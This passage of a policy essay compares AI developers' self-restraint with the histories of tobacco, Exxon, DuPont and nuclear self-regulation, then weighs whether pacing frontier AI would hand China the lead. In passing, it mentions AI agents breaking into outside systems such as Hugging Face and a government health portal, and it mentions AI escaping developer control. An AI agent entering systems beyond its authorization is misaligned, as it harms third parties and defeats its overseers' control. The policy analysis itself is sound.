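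Weissman had made an if-then commitment, and Philip Morris decided for itself whether the condition had been met. It could keep selling cigarettes without openly breaking the promise as long as it never admitted the harm. One Percent Rule's *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* quotes a 1969 memo in which an executive at another company, Brown & Williamson, explained the method: "Doubt is our product".

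In January 1964, the US Surgeon General published a report that found that smoking causes lung cancer in men and estimated that the average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely to develop it as a nonsmoker. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs from 1966, but the same law prevented regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. A ban on television and radio advertising followed in 1971. Many people quit over the following decades, but tobacco companies kept denying that anyone had proved their products caused disease.

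### How insiders and lawsuits changed tobacco

Smokers and their families brought more than 800 lawsuits against tobacco companies between 1954 and 1994, and the companies paid no damages in any of them. The companies argued both that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer and that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk.

Two insiders helped undermine this defense. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied about 4,000 pages of the company's documents, which reached the press and a California professor, Stanton Glantz, in 1994. In a 1963 document, the company's top lawyer called nicotine addictive. Its chief executive denied that nicotine was addictive before Congress in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, who led research at Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993, testified in 1995 about what its executives knew, although he had signed a confidentiality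 agreement. CBS delayed its interview with him for about three months because its lawyers feared that the company would sue.

The Surgeon General had told the public 30 years earlier that smoking kills. The two men added proof of what the companies had known and denied. State governments could use that proof better than smokers could, because the states sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, and the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Rivalry among the companies also helped the states. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, settled with several states in 1996 and 1997 and gave them internal documents.

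In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also gave up billboard ads and cartoon characters, and closed the organizations they had used to dispute the science. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers paid much of the bill, but the higher price also led people to smoke less. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public for half a century. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes in 2009, but denied it the power to ban them outright.

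Lawsuits made tobacco companies pay for past harm and advertise less, but the companies still sell cigarettes, even though tobacco is the favorite example of a restrained industry. An editorial that DT Next reprinted as *Product liability* argues that lawsuits forced the makers of cars, airplanes, tobacco and opioids to change, and so would work on AI companies. Liability did change what tobacco companies did, but only after millions of people had died, so the tobacco case is weak evidence that liability would stop an AI company before a first catastrophe.

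### What Exxon's scientists projected

James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's top managers in 1977 on how burning fossil fuels was warming the planet. A year later he wrote that humanity had perhaps five to ten years before it might have to make hard decisions about energy. Exxon then paid for its own research on the subject.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 percent were accurate. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Over the 49 years since Black's briefing, that rate gives about 1°C, close to the warming that has occurred.

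Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no change. Exxon's projections averaged 72 percent. Those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. Exxon's scientists expected human-caused warming to first become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, which was about right.

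The company's public statements were very different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. Supran and Oreskes found in 2017 that 80 percent of the internal documents they examined accepted that people were warming the climate, while 81 percent of the newspaper advertisements they studied expressed doubt about it. Many of those advertisements came from Mobil before it merged with Exxon in 1999, so the contrast is partly between two companies. ExxonMobil denies hiding what it knew, and its scientists did publish much of their work in journals.

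That defense has some merit and an uncomfortable implication for AI. Exxon's forecasts were about as good as those of independent scientists, so governments had the essential facts by the 1980s and still did little. Exxon and its allies worked to weaken the response, but oil and coal were also useful and cheap, and no country wanted to give them up alone. Better whistleblowers would probably not have made much difference. Journalists found many of Exxon's internal documents in archives and published them in 2015, and a New York court rejected the state's resulting securities fraud case in 2019. Clean energy has spread mostly because governments subsidized it and it became cheap.

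The delays depend on what counts as restraint:

| Restraint | Year | Years since the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| **Tobacco, from Teague's 1953 survey** | | |
| Warning on cigarette packs | 1966 | 13 |
| Ban on broadcast advertising | 1971 | 18 |
| Settlement with 46 states | 1998 | 45 |
| Racketeering judgment | 2006 | 53 |
| Federal authority over cigarettes | 2009 | 56 |
| **Fossil fuels, from Black's 1977 briefing** | | |
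| European cap on emissions from power plants and heavy industry | 2005 | 28 |
| American national cap on carbon emissions | None by 2026 | 49 so far |

### A company that did stop

DuPont, the largest maker of the chlorofluorocarbons then common in refrigerators and spray cans, made a promise much like Weissman's. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory, but in 1975 it advertised that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that the gases were causing a health hazard by depleting the ozone layer.

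DuPont kept the promise 13 years later. When three senators reminded its chief executive of it, he replied in early March 1988 that the evidence was still insufficient. Eleven days later, a panel of scientists organized by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would phase out the gases.

DuPont, a leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), agreed to stop making them because of a scientific finding, even though they were profitable. But the conditions were unusually good. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and it was developing substitutes to sell instead. Six months earlier, governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, which required its rivals to cut production as well. By contrast, a frontier AI developer's main business is its most capable models, it has no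 substitute to sell in place of the next one, and no treaty limits its competitors.

### Why self-regulation worked better for reactors than for chemicals

Companies might regulate one another if an accident at one would damage them all. After the 1984 leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Americans lost trust in the chemical industry as a whole. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s. Its trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all of its members, about 180 companies, had to adopt.

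King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. The program had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste continually but decided by how much, and could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. A board member of the trade association that ran the program described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

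The researchers used federal data on toxic emissions, adjusting for the size and industry of each plant. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than other companies. There was no sign that the program made its members better, though this doesn't prove that it made them worse, since companies had chosen whether to join. King and Lenox think such a program can act as a "smoke screen", because careless members look the same as careful ones. The association later replaced the codes with a new management system and required outside checks on security, its representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002).

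The nuclear industry's program was much stricter. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, so the institute deserves only part of the credit.

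*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies this history to frontier AI, attributes the institute's power to insurance and the backing of a federal regulator. Plant owners have to belong to the institute to buy insurance from a company they jointly own, and the institute's inspections affect what they pay. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. The regulator can take away a plant's license. In one case the institute passed damaging information to the regulator, and the plant owner's two top executives lost their jobs.

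The threat of a shared bad reputation is therefore not enough, since both industries faced it. The reactor operators also had outside inspectors, financial incentives and a government that could close them down. A shared reputation can even encourage concealment. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle out of court.

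AI safety frameworks were at first closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear model. Developers graded themselves, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no outside body could object when Anthropic revised its policy. METR's embedded staff and the European Commission's new powers have since moved Anthropic somewhat toward the nuclear model, but its evaluators still cannot affect its insurance premiums or revoke its license.

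The nuclear case is also hard to copy because most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies whose prices the state regulated. A company that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but did not lose customers to a faster rival. The paper on insurance argues that AI start-ups may fear falling behind more than a rare disaster, since investors abandon companies that stop growing. It recommends compulsory insurance, which it predicts would raise the minimum level of safety but would not make companies as careful as society would want.

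### What changes when executives warn of the danger

Cigarette companies did not advertise the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril, who works for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies have reversed this strategy by talking about distant catastrophes so that politicians neglect present harms such as discrimination. He notes that Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause but did not pause. It is reasonable to suspect that the warnings benefit AI companies, but many researchers with nothing to sell give the same warnings, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were a present harm.

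AI executives' public warnings make their companies easier to restrain in some ways. Proving what the cigarette companies knew took 40 years and a stolen archive. By contrast, when several nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company in late 2026, they could quote the executives, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The groups want a California court to block further development of the most advanced models.

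Florida also asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If any of these cases succeeds, a court will have halted a product's development before the worst harm occurs, which no court did with the tobacco companies. The tobacco record gives little reason to expect that, though the break-ins have caused some damage that judges can consider.

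Lawmakers have also moved faster on AI than they did on tobacco. Smokers waited 13 years for a warning label, while California's AI disclosure law took effect just over three years after ChatGPT appeared. The executives' warnings probably helped, although AI companies have lobbied against many of the stricter bills.

However, warnings about AI reduce sales much less than warnings about cigarettes did. People who learned that cigarettes cause cancer had a personal reason to quit. A business that buys Claude bears almost none of the risk of a catastrophe, and it gains nothing by giving Claude up while its competitors keep using AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* observed in 2025 that Anthropic's warnings had not stopped it from gaining customers. Some buyers may even take a claim that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is capable.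 The warnings have not driven investors away either. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that the companies issue them while raising record sums, and that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees recently sold $6.6 billion of shares.

Amodei and Hassabis have said they would stop if everyone else did. Russell finds this remarkable and knows of no precedent in the history of capitalism, according to Gardels in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel did the opposite and agreed on a joint strategy of denial. Their meeting shows that having only a few companies does not guarantee a good agreement, since a small group can coordinate a denial as easily as a pause.

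### A disaster that would hit the companies too

Smoking kills people one at a time, usually decades after they start, and a cigarette company can prosper throughout. An AI catastrophe could kill AI executives too, which gives them a motive for caution that tobacco executives lacked. Even a smaller disaster could ruin the AI industry. Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* reports that the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge compares the danger to the Hindenburg fire, which ended public interest in airships.

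How much this helps depends on whether companies act before or after a disaster. The chemical and nuclear companies acted afterward. One AI chief executive told Russell that governments would not intervene effectively without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case, because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible disaster. Three Mile Island released little radiation and caused no deaths that researchers could detect, yet it transformed the American nuclear industry. That suggests a slightly more hopeful possibility, that a frightening accident can be enough if people can see how much worse it might have been. OpenAI's break-ins have led to pauses and bills, but not yet to anything like the nuclear institute.

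### Benefits, evidence and time

AI is more like oil than tobacco in how useful it is. Society would lose little if tobacco disappeared, but oil moves food and medicine, and advanced AI may help cure diseases. Large benefits make a ban less popular. However, a pause in frontier AI development should be easier to accept than fuel rationing. Burning less oil means giving up something people already use, unless they have a substitute, whereas a pause would leave every existing model in service and customers would lose only the improvements they had expected.

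The evidence of danger is also weaker for AI. By 1964 scientists could count deaths from smoking, and Exxon's researchers had a physical theory that made numerical predictions they could check, while Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is a personal judgment. Much of the doubt about AI's danger is genuine, so companies don't need to manufacture it, and a sincere executive can more easily keep going. AI executives can be accused of continuing despite believing the risk is large, but it would be unfair to say they know their products will kill people, as cigarette executives did.

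The biggest difference is how much time is available. A country that acted late on smoking could still save later generations, because quitting lowers a person's risk and each death leaves the rest of society intact. Humanity might not get a second chance after losing control of AI. The race that Gan modeled lasts 18 months, whereas 45 years passed between Teague's survey and the settlement, and even DuPont took 13 years to keep its promise.

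## Whether slowing at home gives China the lead

DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs only after a treaty had bound its rivals too, and no treaty binds Chinese AI developers. Many people object that if American companies stop, Chinese companies will reach the same capability some months later, with weaker safeguards and under an authoritarian government. On this view, stopping would not make the world safer.

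When a reporter asked President Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also thinks winning would help the country deal with the risks. David Sacks has put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

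Dario Amodei drew a narrower conclusion in September, writing that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, but no more (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). He therefore wants to combine pacing with measures that lengthen the lead, including restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On this view, the size of the lead limits how much time the United States can devote to safety.

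### How far behind Chinese models are

In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing agency, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind American models (CAISI 2026). The agency used the pattern of right and wrong answers on test tasks to work out how hard each task was and how capable each model was, then checked when American models had first reached DeepSeek's level.

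The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the private result deserves more weight.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American models by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which took first place on a popular coding leaderboard. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, British and American government testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which is better evidence than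 the leaderboard for a decision about dangerous capabilities. In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models achieved it 20 times on average.

Later estimates vary. In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reported that researchers put the gap at three to six months. At the end of November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it might widen to nine. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to estimates based on release dates, because American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. Six months is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by several months in either direction.

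As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all these figures measure how long ago American models could do what Chinese models do now. Anyone deciding whether to slow down needs a forecast of how long Chinese developers would take to reach today's American level, which depends on how much help they get from the United States.

### What Chinese developers take from American ones

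The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, ChinaTalk reports. That advantage alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one.

Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The company has a commercial interest in stopping them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. Some evidence comes from ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation and acknowledged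 that it was falling behind as a result.

Chinese companies would still learn from American ones if distillation ended, because knowing that something is possible is often enough to make rivals put serious effort into it. Epoch AI notes that several other developers built their own reasoning models soon after OpenAI released its first.

Chips are harder to replace. By the end of 2027, about two thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in foreign data centers, because American rules forbid selling the best chips to Chinese companies but not renting them out. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said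 that his company's problem was never money but bans on chip shipments, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

Export controls can therefore give America more time if governments enforce them. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Anthropic has argued that closing the loopholes for chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Trump administration has instead allowed Nvidia to sell China one of its better chips, the H200, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that America can't slow down for even a month.

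China can retaliate against the controls by withholding rare earths, which American industry needs, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that China would like the United States to lift such "containment measures" if it wants cooperation on AI. Amodei wants both a longer lead over China and an agreement with it, but pursuing the lead makes an agreement harder to reach.

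### How much of the lead a slowdown would use

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and each new model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help build the next, as Amodei proposes. If each wait delays the next model by its full length and Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead shrinks to three or four months after one wait. It is gone after two waits of 90 days or three of 60.

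The lead lasts longer if followers depend on the leader. This table shows how many waits it would take to use up six months:

| Chinese delay for each month of American delay | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3 | 2 |
| **Half a month** | 6 | 4 |
| **Three quarters of a month** | 12 | 8 |
| **A full month** | Never used up | Never used up |

The Institute for Progress's estimate gives some support to the middle rows. But followers depend less on the leader as they get closer, since a company that has caught up has nothing left to copy. Later waits would therefore lose more of the lead than the first ones.

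The effect of a complete American stop is easier to estimate. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. If China would be 13 months behind on its own resources and American help has cut that to six and a half, it would need between six and a half and 13 months to reach today's frontier. On these numbers, the United States would keep its lead if it paused for a few months but lose it if it paused for two years.

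The effect also depends on what is delayed. If companies hold models back from the public for longer, Chinese developers have less to copy, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even grow. A rule that only keeps a company from using its new model for research could narrow the gap. If the model went on sale during the wait, a Chinese company could learn from it before the company that built it was allowed to use it for research. Delaying the sale as well would prevent this, but the company would lose revenue.

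The American advantage in computing power lets American companies slow down with less risk of losing the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If the same relationship holds at smaller scales, an American company that halved its research computing would still be about a third faster than its Chinese counterpart. However, China might pool its resources, and four Chinese companies of that size would together have slightly more computing power than the American one.

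Parrack also argues that a lead is worth little if China can steal it overnight. No leading American developer is on course to keep out state hackers, so delaying development to improve security might protect more of the lead than it would lose.

### Whether Chinese developers are less cautious

Some of the evidence supports the objection. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when government testers asked it to. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights less than two weeks after launch, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. Chinese developers did poorly in the 2025 safety index, but so did Meta and xAI.

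Chinese developers have made safety promises too. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had not published a safety framework by the following March. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that covered safety testing. China's official AI safety framework of September 2025 lists loss of control among the dangers. These statements are evidence that people in China take the problem seriously enough to write about it, but weaker evidence of what a company would do with a dangerous model.

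Chinese officials have shown little enthusiasm for pacing. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei does want China to stay behind. At a summit in New Delhi that month, President Xi Jinping instead called for open source and a global pact on governing AI, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. A pact could help, but open-sourcing dangerous models makes them harder to contain.

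### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that describing AI as a race between nations is dangerous even if no such race exists, because governments that believe in one may hurry, neglect safety and treat cooperation as weakness. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese drive to build superintelligence first, and that American belief in such a drive could bring it about.

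A false belief that the other side will race leads to the same choice as a true one, as in the assurance game. In Washington, Qian met several people who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown, but none could say how big. If no lead is ever enough, the objection can justify racing forever, whatever the test results. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

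But changing the language would not end the competition. Zhang rejected distillation partly because he thought it would never let ByteDance surpass the frontier, so at least one large Chinese company wants to surpass it. American companies would still be racing one another if China had no AI industry.

### The hotline and what each state could check

Neither the American nor the Chinese government would benefit from an AI system that escaped its developer's control. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 also entered an Australian government health portal, and more capable agents could do as much damage in either country.

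Before Xi visited Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a system for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. The warnings might cover rogue AI systems anywhere in the world, or an autonomous action that the other side could mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold regular talks, and they planned the next round for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

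In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Even a perfect channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

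If the two sides agreed to a limit, each would have to check that the other was keeping to it. Large data centers are hard to hide. One with 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.5 kilowatts with cooling, needs 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the building and its power lines, but they can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Checking that would take inspectors or trusted monitoring equipment inside. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends building a fully verifiable data center, paying for research on verification, and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's help.

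Checks might be easiest to start with rented chips, because the owner of a data center in Malaysia or Norway already knows who its customers are and how many chips they use. The American lead also helps a little, since China would have to cheat undetected for months to catch up. China has no lead to protect it if American companies cheat, so it would probably demand stricter checks on them than it offered in return.

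### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. If Chinese models fall well behind on private tests over the next year, that will suggest they depend heavily on American ones. Tighter chip limits could also set them back, but if ByteDance keeps up while its Chinese rivals lose ground, the loss of distilled data is the more likely cause.

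An American slowdown of several months would be a more direct test. Anthropic's six-week training delay is too short, because estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ by more than six weeks. If all the leading American companies slowed down for six months and the gap on private tests shrank by much less than that, Sacks would be wrong that China simply races ahead. If it shrank by the full six months, American companies would have as little room to slow down as Amodei fears.

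The claim about caution would be weaker if a Chinese developer kept a profitable model off the market because of a dangerous test result, or if Beijing blocked the release of the model's weights. A verification trial could settle whether an agreement is practical. American and Chinese inspectors would each try to tell whether a data center in the other country was secretly training a model, while its operators did their best to fool them.
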